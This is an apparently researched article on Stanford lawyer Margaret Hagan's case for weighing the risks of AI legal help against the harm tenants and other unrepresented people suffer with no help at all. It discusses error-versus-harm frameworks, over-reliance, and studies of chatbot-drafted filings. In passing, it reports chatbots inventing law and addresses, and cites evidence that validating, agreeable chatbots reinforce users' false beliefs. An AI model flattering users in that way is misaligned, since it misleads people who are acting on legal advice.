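# Margaret Hagan on the risks of AI legal help and the harm of having no help

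## Who Margaret Hagan is and why the justice gap matters to her argument

Margaret Hagan is a lawyer and designer who directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford Law School. The Lab tries to make the US civil justice system, which handles disputes over matters such as rent, debt and divorce, easier for people to use. Since 2023 Hagan has written and spoken about people who ask AI chatbots for help with these problems. A chatbot can give a tenant the wrong deadline or make up a law, and the tenant may believe it. But a tenant who gets no legal help can also lose her home, and Hagan wants the people who decide what AI may do to count that harm as well. She argues for standards, testing and supervision instead of prohibition. Her argument needs a broad definition of legal help, one that covers information, advice, document drafting and representation, whether from a lawyer, a court clerk or software.

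Hagan has a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate from Queen's University Belfast. According to Stanford Law School, she specializes in applying human-centered design to the legal system. Designers who take this approach study how people use something, then rework it to suit them. Stanford launched the Lab in February 2016 and put Hagan, a recent graduate, in charge. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Launches Design Lab to Make Law More Accessible* (2016) mentioned modest first projects, including courtroom signs that a lay person could follow and a tool for courts to text people with open cases.

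Her work since then has covered forms, paper notices, websites and the design of courthouses, according to Stanford Law School's faculty page *Margaret Hagan*. Eviction became a main subject. The Lab led three rounds of an Eviction Prevention Learning Lab with the National League of Cities, an association of city governments, and audited what Google Search returns to people looking for legal help, as Stanford University's page on *Margaret Hagan* records. The Google audit is the earlier project closest to her work on chatbots, since both concern people at home looking online for help with a legal problem.

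The Lab also worked on machine learning before it turned to chatbots. With Suffolk University's LIT Lab, it built Learned Hands, an online game in which players read people's accounts of their problems and tag the legal issues in them. Developers can use the tags to train software to spot a housing problem even when the person describing it never uses the word "law". Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes the current program, which is wider. Researchers give members of the public a fictional legal problem and watch them ask an AI about it. Housing lawyers and court staff rate AI answers. The Lab collects incidents in which chatbots got the law wrong, and it builds tools for legal aid offices that defend tenants. Student teams in Hagan's classes do much of this work with courts and legal aid groups, so Lab reports often include a team's findings or a partner's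 estimates, which may not reflect Hagan's own opinion.

### The size of the gap

The justice gap is the difference between the civil legal help people need and the help they get. In the United States, it arises because the Constitution guarantees a lawyer to someone accused of a crime, but not to someone sued by a landlord or creditor. People who cannot pay for a lawyer depend on legal aid, whose largest funder is the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), a nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974.

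Hagan relies on a figure from the Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), which found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected their lives. "Low-income" means a household at or below 125% of the federal poverty line, a group of about 50 million people. The survey organization NORC questioned more than 5,000 adults, 2,003 of them low-income. Its interviewers went through a list of 81 specific problems, so respondents could report a problem even if they hadn't thought of it as a legal matter.

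The 92% figure is easy to misread because it counts problems rather than people, and it combines problems for which people got no help with those for which they got some help but not enough. The difference between no help and inadequate help matters a lot to Hagan's argument, because a chatbot can much more easily improve on no help than on a short talk with a paralegal.

Hagan and Amy Groff, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, also present the gap as growing. They wrote in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* (2024) that the number had risen to 92% from 86% five years earlier. Both figures are real, but the rise is doubtful because the 86% covered problems of any severity, while the 92% covered only substantial ones. The list of problems and the way interviewers chose which ones to follow up had also changed. Legal Services Corporation itself warns that only the general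 magnitudes of the estimates can be compared, not the precise figures. The two surveys do support the conclusion that the gap was very large both times.

There seems to be no newer figure than the 92%. In April 2026, the Legal Services Corporation still cited it from its "most recent survey" in *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026).

Most people who go without legal help drop out before they reach anyone. Low-income Americans sought legal help for only a quarter of their substantial problems. Among those who had let a problem go without seeking help, 46% gave worry about cost as a reason. Cost cannot be the only reason, though, since people with incomes at least four times the poverty line sought help for just 32% of their substantial problems.

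Many people who do go to legal aid offices still don't get enough help. For four weeks in the autumn of 2021, every office that LSC funds logged each eligible request. Scaled up to a year, those requests covered 1.9 million problems. The offices turned away 49% for lack of resources and could fully resolve only 56% of the problems they took on. About 29% of all the problems (56% of the 51% taken on) therefore got enough help. LSC reports the other 71%, or 1.4 million problems a year, as unmet.

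More money would help with the second loss. LSC has $540 million for 2026 and says that $2.14 billion would let its offices serve the eligible people they now turn away. The White House has proposed closing LSC. Even the full sum would do little for people who never contact an office, which is one reason Hagan is interested in a tool that people already have on their phones. She and Groff say that more volunteer hours from lawyers will not be enough.

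These numbers don't measure harm, though. A person can go without legal help and come out fine, or have a lawyer and lose. The gap matters to an argument about AI only if going without help hurts people, and it is easier to see how in a single case.

### One tenant and a deadline

Suppose a tenant falls behind on her rent. Her landlord serves her with an eviction notice, and when she stays, he sues. The court papers give a deadline for filing a written answer. The heating was broken all winter and the landlord ignored her, but she doesn't know whether that counts as a defense or which form to put it on. She calls a legal aid hotline and can't get through. She tries again the next day and waits on hold until her break is over. The deadline passes, and the landlord asks for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who did not respond. The court grants it without hearing about the heating.

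The tenant is invented, but what happens to her is not unusual. Americans file about 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Many defendants in eviction, debt and foreclosure cases never turn up, and default judgments follow. Lawyers call a person who takes part in a case without a lawyer a self-represented litigant, but our tenant did not take part in hers.

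Her hotline could well be the one in San Bernardino County, California. The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino worked with a team of Stanford students in 2024 and 2025, and Stanford Legal Design Lab's *A prototype report on an AI-Powered Drafting of Reasonable Accommodation Demand Letters* (2025) describes their project. The society's hotline gets more than 100 calls a day from tenants, which a handful of paralegals and housing attorneys handle. It serves around 9,000 to 10,000 clients a year, and an estimated 15,000 more calls never reach help. One tenant may call several times, so the estimate doesn't show how many households went without help. The scale is plausible, though, because 100 calls each working day comes to roughly 25,000 a year, which is about the sum of the clients served and the calls that never reach help.

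People who get through to legal aid do not always get enough help. The students looked at letters in which tenants with disabilities ask landlords for an exception to a rule, for example to keep a service animal in a building that bans pets. A caller tells her story to an intake worker and then again, often days later, to an attorney. The attorney may write the letter or give her a template and ask her to write it herself. If she writes it, the attorney might not have time to check it closely. She could then fall into LSC's category of people who got some help but not enough.

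### People already ask chatbots

Some people in this position now turn to a general chatbot. The most careful count so far comes from a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four US state courts. Researchers at HAI and Stanford's RegLab published the study in November 2026 and summarized it in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

Their first difficulty was that AI-text detectors do badly on legal prose. Lawyers reuse stock phrases and a narrow vocabulary, so detectors have little evidence to work with. On one set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% as AI-written, depending on its settings.

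To calibrate their detectors, the Stanford researchers needed filings that they could be sure involved AI. They took them from the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges caught parties citing AI hallucinations, which are invented outputs such as a case that no court ever decided. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the researchers used nearly 1,000 of these filings, along with a group of controls. They then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like the hallucinated filings than like anything from before ChatGPT. They consider the method conservative.

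KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reported that more than a third of this year's civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI-assisted writing. In Santa Clara, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, 19% of their complaints showed these signs in 2024 and 72% did in 2026, compared with about a third of attorneys' complaints in 2026.

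This is weaker evidence about the tenant than the 72% makes it seem, because complaints come from people who sue, and she is being sued. A count of filings also misses anyone who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice and then files nothing. Still, the study makes it hard to maintain that people without lawyers will stay away from AI until the legal profession approves of it.

A related change has appeared in federal courts. *Pro Se Automation* (*pro se* is the Latin legal term for representing oneself) covers about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits. The self-represented share had stood near 11% for years and reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of chatbots. AI may be bringing in people who would once have given up, but the timing does not prove that chatbots caused the rise. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looks for the link in the wording of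 federal complaints. Its researchers did not survey litigants, so they too had to infer AI use from drafting style.

US states forbid the unauthorized practice of law, which is giving legal advice or services without a license. A website can explain in general terms how an eviction works, but if it tells one tenant which defense to put in her answer, it may be breaking this rule. Hagan and Groff report that legal aid groups struggle to work out what the rule allows for software that serves the public, and they think this may be a greater obstacle than the rules on lawyers' own use of AI.

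A licensing rule makes most sense if the person it protects can go to someone with a license. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers on the Bay Area study, was thinking of people who cannot when he told Focal News that AI could produce better complaints than people with hardly any legal knowledge write on their own. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at HAI who did not work on the study, was less optimistic. She said that the use of AI does not indicate whether a document is good, and that if AI helps people draft documents but not win cases, they will have to expect less of it.

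A chatbot might give the tenant the right deadline and tell her to file an answer, but also refer her to a hotline that does not exist. A housing lawyer would be ashamed of that reply, but the error would not necessarily harm her, because she may still file on time and get her hearing. If the chatbot instead gave her a deadline two days too late, she would think she had time and stop ringing the real hotline, when she might have got through on the third try. Whoever decides whether she should have the chatbot needs something to compare it with, and Hagan's argument depends on whether that is a good lawyer or no help at all.

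## What can go wrong: errors, harms and over-reliance

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Margaret Hagan's Stanford Legal Design Lab and the Self Represented Litigation Network held a one-hour online session on AI and legal help with court staff, legal aid lawyers, civic technologists, government employees and academics. The Lab's *Opportunities & Risks for AI, Legal Help, and Access to Justice* lists the risks the participants raised. They worried that people would rely on AI without judging how good it was, and that it would give inaccurate or biased information. They also mentioned fraud, companies putting profit ahead of the public interest, the lack of empathy or human support, and unequal access to the tools. The Lab offered the list as a first typology for others to build on.

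The list mixes different kinds of problems. A wrong deadline is an error in an answer, over-reliance is a mistake in how a person uses an answer, and unequal access affects people who never got an answer. The list also doesn't show how serious each risk is, a problem Hagan addressed later the same year.

### Separating the error from the harm

In autumn 2023, Stanford Legal Design Lab published Hagan's post *How do we measure mistakes and harms of legal services?* She begins by complaining that regulators and industry groups discuss consumer protection too vaguely for anyone to tell whether one lawyer or app protects consumers better than another. She had been auditing AI platforms and needed something she could measure.

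Hagan found a model in research on medical safety, where experts classify the mistakes a doctor or device can make separately from what patients suffer afterward, which they rank by seriousness. She called the separation "somewhat of a revelation". An error is a fault in the help given, whether or not anyone suffers from it, and a harm is a bad consequence for the person helped or for others. A nurse who brings a patient the wrong pill has made an error even if the patient notices and refuses it.

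Hagan's draft protocol has three steps. The assessor first identifies the kind of service, such as giving advice, filling in a court document, screening someone for eligibility or negotiating. Next, the assessor names the mistake. The provider may have misstated the law, or stated it correctly in words the person couldn't follow, or the person may have misread a good answer. Hagan also counts bias, disrespect, leaked private data, slowness and unreasonable fees. Finally, the assessor asks whether harm followed. The person may have failed to raise a defense, brought a hopeless claim, spent money for nothing or become so discouraged that they avoid the courts next time.

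None of these steps is specific to AI, because Hagan wanted to compare new tools with human lawyers and with no service at all. If a paralegal calls back after the deadline, that also counts as an error. Unlike the medical lists, the draft doesn't rank the harms, so a lost defense appears next to an unnecessary fee. Early in 2024, after a conference session on AI, Stanford Legal Design Lab wrote that the field still had no clear typology of mistakes, harms and their severity.

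Hagan's example shows why she wanted two lists. A chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has 60 days to pay her back rent before the landlord can sue. She sends him a screenshot, and he gives her the 60 days. The chatbot made an error, but the tenant came to no harm and is better off than if it had given her the correct information.

Now suppose the real period is three days and this landlord has a lawyer. He sues on the fourth day. The tenant gets the court papers, but she has read that he can't sue yet, so she assumes they are a bluff and files nothing. The court enters a default judgment and she loses her home, though she may have had a good defense. The chatbot gave the same answer both times, and only the landlord behaved differently. Researchers who checked that answer against the law would mark it wrong in both cases, but they still wouldn't know how many tenants it hurt.

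Bluffing with an AI-written letter does seem to work sometimes. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI on their own legal problems. Several wrote that a lawyer-style letter had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord waived a fee minutes after getting one. Users reported a good result in 50% of disputes with an individual who had no lawyer, and in about 26% when the individual had one. Those percentages come from only 18 and 31 posts, and people choose which stories to tell. Still, a bluff would probably work less well on someone with a lawyer.

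The landlord who agreed to wait gave up weeks in which he could have sued, because of a false statement about his rights. Hagan mentions harm to the "broader community" in her third step, but nearly every harm on her list happens to the user. She treats the 60-day case as harmless, though it was harmless only to the tenant.

### What people ask, and what makes a good answer

In *Stanford Prof On Using Legal AI To Help Real People* (Poggio, 2024), an interview for the legal news service Law360, Hagan said that invented case law gets most of the headlines about AI's quality, but that most people don't use AI for extensive legal research. They ask what rules apply to their own problem, when the deadline falls and what rights they have.

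In the same interview, she said an answer should spot the legal issues, explain the rules and deadlines that apply, and give the person a plan, with steps to take, services that can help, and forms or digital tools to use. The problems she listed were imaginary laws, cases from the wrong jurisdiction, law that no longer applies, bias, and hateful or offensive language.

Her point about headlines needs some updating, because people now also use chatbots to write documents. In 77% of the accounts that Owens and colleagues studied, the user had AI draft something, and some of these drafts were court filings, where an invented case can do real damage. About 13% of the accounts involved hallucinated or incorrect law or citations. But one near miss involved the kind of everyday error Hagan had in mind, when a user almost failed to serve a defendant after relying on a court address that the AI had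 made up.

Hagan had already begun to turn her list into criteria. For a December 2023 workshop paper, *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help*, she proposed 22 criteria and had legal aid lawyers, courthouse self-help staff and administrators of legal help websites review them. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* sets out the criteria in detail. A rater checks, for instance, whether the answer fits the person's state or county, whether it misstates any law, procedure or form, and whether it asks for important facts the person left out.

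Hagan (2024) interviewed community members for *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, asking whether and how they would use AI after getting something like an eviction notice. She wanted their views to balance what lawyers and regulators assume people need.

For Hagan's *Measuring What Matters*, a JURIX 2024 conference paper, 46 community members tried AI legal help tools and said how useful and trustworthy they found them. Twenty-one legal professionals ranked evaluation criteria by importance, and legal experts rated real AI answers. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Interviewing Legal Experts on the Quality of AI Answers* describes part of this rating, in which landlord-tenant experts saw two answers to the same question, picked the better one and explained their choice aloud.

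Hagan concluded that an answer has to be accurate but that accuracy is not enough. A tenant can learn that her landlord is breaking the law and still not know what to do. An answer that tells her to file a response and links to the form helps her more, even if it is slightly less precise. Some accurate answers are also risky. Many states let tenants withhold rent when a landlord won't make repairs, but tenants easily get the procedure wrong and many landlords retaliate with an eviction case, so Hagan wants answers that mention this right to include a warning. But she is wary of too many warnings, because someone who can't get a lawyer may give up when told to consult one. Both users and experts gave legal citations a low priority.

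The most harmful errors in the study concerned procedure, such as a wrong deadline, court or legal step. Hagan also thinks partly true answers are more dangerous than completely wrong ones, because people are more likely to believe them. That is hard to reconcile with her preference for useful answers over precise ones. Her own model answer tells the tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days", and adds that the period may differ. A tenant who has five days but remembers only the seven could miss the deadline. A little imprecision may be acceptable for most details if it makes the plan clearer, but deadlines need to be exact.

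These findings rest on interviews, rankings and ratings, and the researchers did not follow tenants to the end of their cases. The experts are probably right about deadlines, but they predicted harm from an answer rather than observing it.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means acting on an AI's output with more trust than its quality warrants, usually without checking it. It is easy to confuse with hallucination, which is a fault in the output rather than in how someone uses it. A litigant who looks up a case that a chatbot cited, finds that it doesn't exist and deletes it has not over-relied on the chatbot, even though it hallucinated. Someone can also over-rely on a correct answer, as when a tenant reads that her state allows tenants to withhold rent and stops paying that afternoon without checking further.

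The class that Hagan teaches with Nóra Al Haider found another failure in which the AI invented nothing, but could leave out a tenant's request. Hagan and Al Haider (2026), in *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, describe a student team's prototype chatbot that interviews tenants with disabilities and drafts letters asking landlords for accommodations. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long interview could exceed that limit. A tenant might ask early on to keep an emotional support animal, talk for a long time about other things, and get a letter that didn't mention the animal. The letter would still read as fluent and professional, and everything in it could be true, but the landlord would have no obligation to allow the animal because he hadn't been asked to.

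Someone might have reread a clumsy letter. The team planned for an attorney to review each draft, but an attorney who sees only the letter can't know what the tenant said in the interview. The students' solution was to store the key facts as the tenant gives them and to write the letter from that record instead of from the conversation.

Another team worked on a tool for tenants who had already lost by default and were days from a lockout. When the students tried to make it fail, they found that stressed users tended to over-trust polished output, and they dropped the idea of letting tenants use it alone. This evidence is limited because some testers were educated people playing tenants in a quiet classroom. But even they seemed ready to accept the output unchecked, though they understood the tool, and a frightened tenant would probably be no more careful.

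Tone can add to the problem. In 2023, the Lab's stakeholders worried that AI would lack empathy, and empathy counts in an answer's favor under the Lab's quality criteria. The team with the letter-writing chatbot therefore made it sympathetic, since many of its users would be in distress. People in the field responded that too much warmth could lead users to treat the chatbot as a person or rely on it for emotional support. Hagan and Al Haider write that a tool that is too warm "invites a reliance it cannot live up to", while one that is too cold may drive a frightened person away. The students decided that the chatbot should briefly acknowledge that a situation sounds hard and then move on to the letter.

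People bring their fears to chatbots. JUSTICE, a British charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, an online research panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The British researchers asked for conversations that had already taken place, whereas Hagan's Lab had used fictional problems, and 77 people shared theirs.

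Many of these conversations were about the everyday matters Hagan had described, such as tenancy deposits, refunds, dismissal and what to expect in court. Some users said they were frightened or overwhelmed and asked for reassurance. One wanted the chatbot to agree that they had a medical negligence claim. JUSTICE points to evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs, so someone who seeks comfort along with legal advice may get worse advice. However, the researchers have not yet assessed the replies, and participants chose which conversations to share.

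In their data, only 6% of the chatbot users, about 14 people, had relied on AI alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. But someone can talk to a friend and read a government website without checking whether a deadline is right, and chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34% against 45%). On Reddit, only 17% of the accounts that Owens and colleagues collected mentioned any independent check, although some people may have checked without saying so.

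The survey is also relevant to the stakeholders' fear of unequal access. Among people with a recent dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Users were also more likely to be men and to have jobs. The survey used an online panel, which can't reach people who are never online, so the real gap is probably wider. Ellen Lefley, JUSTICE's deputy legal director, said in New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) that AI was meeting some unmet need but not helping the most excluded.

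### How often chatbots get it wrong now

The best-known hallucination rates for AI answers to legal questions are out of date. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite a 2024 study that found rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Newer models have long since replaced both, and the study's questions were about federal court cases, which few tenants ask about.

The closest thing to a measurement for current models is a November 2026 audit by Escher, Elliott and colleagues, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They took 65 court cases in which judges had found someone guilty of unauthorized practice of law. They rewrote each one as a first-person account of the victim's problem, with follow-up requests for advice or documents, and put them to 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. Of nearly 27,000 responses, 58.4% contained help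 that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer chatbots gave more of this help and suggested seeing a lawyer less often.

The 58.4% includes excellent legal advice as well as terrible advice, so it is not an error rate. Some of these responses might be good by Hagan's criteria, since she wants answers that fit the person's situation and tell them what to do. Hagan has written that a test based on unauthorized practice doesn't necessarily correspond to what consumers need.

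The audit's evidence on quality comes from four attorneys, who each read ten conversations in their own field: immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. They found a lot of incomplete and misleading advice, some of it dangerous. They were most troubled that the chatbots invited people to rely on them without asking for essential facts. In immigration conversations, this produced muddled lists of options, with missteps that could make a migrant more visible to officials seeking to deport them. Forty conversations about high-stakes problems are better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they fail. There seems to be no published error rate for current chatbots answering ordinary people's legal questions.

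High scores on legal tests don't show how well a model would help someone without a lawyer. Lou and Shin point out that the standard tests use questions in which legal experts have already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. Someone with no lawyer may bury the important fact in a long story or leave it out. The tenant with the broken heating didn't know that it might be a defense, so she might never mention it unless the chatbot asked. When Lou and Shin altered a sample of law exam questions to look more like lay people's writing, all three models they tested did worse. They argue that the people whose questions are most likely to produce errors are also the least able to notice them.

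### Harm that comes later

Hagan's 60-day story ends when the landlord agrees. If he changes his mind on day 20, or if the tenant reaches day 60 owing two more months' rent, the error may have done harm after all. Anyone who uses her protocol has to decide when to check for harm, and harm often occurs after everyone has stopped checking.

One student team in Hagan's class built a screener that helps attorneys in Oklahoma work out which charges on a criminal record a person can have cleared. Clients never use the tool themselves. If it makes a mistake that the attorney misses, a court may reject the petition months later, when it is too late to fix. By then, Hagan and Al Haider write in their class report, the failure is "nearly impossible to trace back to a specific output". They add that the people harmed by such a tool are usually not the ones who can report it. If the screener wrongly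 rules someone out, the mistake would be even harder to notice, because there is no petition for a court to reject, and that person may keep failing background checks without learning why.

A count of known harms will make a tool look safer than it is. Among the Reddit stories that described a definite result, good results outnumbered bad ones by roughly 20 to 1. Some of that gap may reflect real success, but a tenant who lost because she never learned she had a defense wouldn't know there was a harm to report.

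Errors and harms are still different, but the objection limits what anyone can conclude from the difference. The absence of reported harm from wrong deadlines is poor evidence that they are harmless. An assessor can find an error on the day the chatbot makes it, so it makes sense to count errors and give more weight to those that could make someone lose a case or a home. Hagan and Al Haider similarly recommend that people who build these tools describe exactly what a bad outcome would look like for the client before they start. Someone has to go back to the clients to learn how often such outcomes happen. JUSTICE plans to interview some of its participants again to begin finding out whether people act on what chatbots tell them and how their disputes turn out.

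## How much risk is acceptable when the alternative is no help

A tool that sometimes gives tenants the wrong deadline compares badly with a good lawyer, but it may compare much better with no help at all. Hagan has asked for both comparisons since her 2023 post on errors and harms for Stanford Legal Design Lab. Her premises are that many people with serious legal problems get no help, that going without help harms them, and that an imperfect tool can leave them better off than they would otherwise have been. If all three are true, a tool should not have to be perfect before people may use it.

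Surveys of the justice gap support the first premise, though some of the people they count got a little help. The second is true of only some people. The no-help baseline is what would have happened to the same person without legal help, so the harm of going without depends on what help would have changed. The tenant with the broken heating has a possible defense, and a default judgment harms her because the court never hears it. Another tenant may owe the rent, have no defense and lose the apartment even with a lawyer. The number of tenants without lawyers doesn't show how many have a possible defense.

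### Whether an imperfect tool leaves people better off

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed the evidence on AI in British civil, family and administrative justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. The review covers 45 tools in use or in development, of which only seven had a public evaluation. Sargeant found no UK study of how an AI-assisted process had affected the people whose cases went through it. Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, uses a tool called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers. Caddy's developers ran a randomized trial but have published only selected results, which cover the experience of the advisers and not of the people they advised.

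Some better evidence is coming. Researchers in London are running a randomized trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters, and expect results in spring 2027. According to Stanford University (2026), Hagan's Lab and Stanford's Rhode Center are also running a trial of a redesigned eviction notice system with paper notices, text-message reminders and free remote access to court documents. None of those features needs AI, but random assignment is the right way to test Hagan's third premise, because the group without the new service shows what would have happened anyway.

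Some outcome data do exist for US federal courts, and they are discouraging. In *The New Pro Se*, the legal scholar Or Cohen-Sasson compared about 2.8 million civil filings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Self-representation rose from 11.33% to 16.94% of cases, much the same rise as *Pro Se Automation* found. Cohen-Sasson then scored 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs, all about civil rights or other federal statutes, for signs of AI drafting, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. Cohen-Sasson used complaints from before ChatGPT's release to set the threshold for flagging one as AI-like.

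Among finished cases in which the plaintiff had not used a court form, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of about six legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the rest. Of the cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged ones (6.4%) and 8.4% of the others. With so few flagged cases, the difference could easily be chance.

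Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations for the dismissals. A chatbot may add legal language without the facts a judge needs, easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases, or a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a weak claim seem strong. The data can't distinguish among these explanations and don't show that AI caused the dismissals.

They also don't answer Hagan's question, because they compare AI-flagged complaints with other complaints that people wrote themselves. Someone who filed only because a chatbot made it possible would otherwise have filed nothing. If the court dismisses her case, she loses time and perhaps a filing fee, but if she wins, she gains something she would never have had. As Cohen-Sasson points out, more filings at a steady win rate mean more wins, and people may value being heard even when they lose. Courts also have to deal with the extra cases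 that fail.

The study is a reason not to count filings as successes, but it is a poor guide to evictions. It covers plaintiffs in federal court, but the tenant is a defendant in state court, where even a weak answer can prevent a default judgment. The new federal plaintiffs also may not be the people Hagan is most concerned about. After ChatGPT's release, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

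### The Perfection Trap

Hagan argues most fully against requiring perfection in her 2026 essay *Why Legal Help AI R+D Gets Stuck*, published on the Stanford Legal Design Lab's website. She describes ten obstacles that hold up research and development, most of them practical, such as confidentiality and access to court records. In the tenth, "The Perfection Trap", a team has refined a tool many times, but leaders won't allow a pilot until it is nearly perfect. They fear liability and bad press, and they compare the tool with an imaginary flawless service, when in reality people often get no help, get wrong information from overworked staff, or miss deadlines because they couldn't reach anyone.

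She adds that nobody holds human legal teams to such a standard. Some evidence suggests they would fail it. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) describes a test in which practicing lawyers scored 69% on average on 200 legal research questions, while four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. Vals AI (2025), the company that ran the test, found that the AI products' average score beat the lawyers' on 150 of the questions. Large law firms helped write the questions, so the results are weak evidence about a legal aid hotline. A more relevant result comes from Hagan's class, where two experienced reviewers checked the same mock eviction notices for legal defects and disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the AI. A tool can't be 99% accurate on a task like this if experts don't agree on the right answers.

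Hagan would keep accuracy standards but vary them according to what happens when a tool is wrong. Calculating a deadline or screening for danger at home requires near-perfect accuracy, but a lower standard is acceptable for explaining a form field or finding a local service, provided there is human backup. An organization could start with the safer functions and add riskier ones as evidence builds up. She also suggests insurance to compensate people whom an approved tool harms.

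It may be difficult to sort functions by risk, because the risk also depends on the person's situation. Hagan contrasts a wrong answer about courthouse hours with a wrong answer about a filing deadline, but a tenant who is given the wrong hours and finds the courthouse closed on the last day to file has missed her deadline too.

Hagan also overstates the benefit when she complains that reviewers dwell on the "5% failure cases" and overlook a "95% improvement over the status quo of no help". If a tool works for 95 people out of 100, some of those 95 would have managed without it. Some of the other five may end up worse off than with no help, like the tenant who trusts a wrong deadline and stops calling the hotline.

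"No help" covers several alternatives. Hagan includes people who handle the problem themselves, ask on Reddit or use a free general chatbot, and she expects all of these to perform much worse than a specialized tool. She may be right about the chatbots, since Sargeant cites research in which AI models made for law were more reliable than general ones on UK legal tasks. But general models improve quickly, so the comparison needs to be repeated with current ones. If a tenant would have reached a paralegal on her third call, the tool should be compared with the paralegal. Hagan asks for "Compared to what?" baselines, meaning data on how accurate, complete and timely people's current help is. Until someone collects this data, nobody can say how much better a tool is than the alternative.

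### The tool for tenants facing a lockout

The strictest limit on this argument comes from the team in Hagan's class that found stressed users over-trusting its lockout tool. The students were working on the motion to set aside, which asks a court to reopen a case that someone lost by default. Some tenants first hear of the lawsuit when the sheriff tells them about the coming lockout. To reopen the case, they have to explain under oath why they missed it, gather documents, and file and serve the papers correctly. There are too few lawyers for this emergency work, so the team planned a tool that tenants could use alone. Without help, these tenants' situation is about as bad as it can be, because they have already lost their cases and will soon be out of their homes.

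The team used AI only to turn the tenant's account into a clear declaration, and kept the legal argument and citations in fixed templates for attorneys to review. Every sentence in the declaration had to come from something she had said or a document she had uploaded. Even so, she couldn't tell whether it was strong enough to reopen her case. The students concluded that a trained person had to check everything before the tenant used it, and they turned the public app into a tool for staff.

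According to Hagan and Al Haider, the team concluded from this that "better than nothing" is the right bar for measuring a tool's impact but "the wrong bar for deciding to release" it. The lack of any other help can justify building the tool, but not releasing an unsupervised version whose failures are predictable.

This principle is more consistent with the Perfection Trap than it first appears. Hagan's essay defends imperfect tools with human oversight, and a sworn court filing is very different from an explanation of a form field. But the principle weakens the argument that the risks of AI should be weighed against the harm of having no help, because a provider may have to withhold a tool that would have helped people on balance.

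A tenant who can't use the students' tool may turn to a general chatbot instead, with no fixed templates and nobody to check the result. Hagan told Poggio in 2024 that AI is "here to stay", and if she is right, withholding a careful tool doesn't protect tenants from over-reliance. The students could reasonably reply that a tenant has more reason to trust a legal aid office's tool than one she found herself, and that the office is responsible for what it releases. But this reply addresses who causes the harm rather than how much harm occurs.

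Supervision also brings back the shortage that led the team to build the tool. Hagan proposes reorganizing the work around the reviewer. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* describes a hypothetical rural office with two attorneys and a paralegal. Its monthly eviction clinic helps 12 to 15 tenants and usually turns away another 50. In the redesigned version, software interviews tenants by text or phone in advance, looks up their court records and drafts their answers. The staff check the drafts with the tenants, and the clinic serves 70 people in one day.

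The office is fictional, and its schedule looks too tight. Hagan allows 20 minutes of attorney time per tenant for this kind of clinic, so 70 tenants would take more than 23 hours, or nearly 12 hours for each of the two attorneys. Ten-minute reviews would fit into a working day, but a hurried attorney may miss more. Supervised tools could probably help many more tenants than the old clinic did, though not everyone who needs help.

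### Other tests of acceptable risk

Hagan and Al Haider gave all five student teams the same five "gates" to pass before a pilot. A tool must give accurate answers, and the people it is for must be able to use it, whatever their language or literacy. A person must control every decision that could harm someone. The organization must be able to fit the tool into its work, and keep it running and up to date after the builders leave. Hagan and Al Haider think passing the first three is probably enough for a trial with real cases, and that the other two matter more for regular use.

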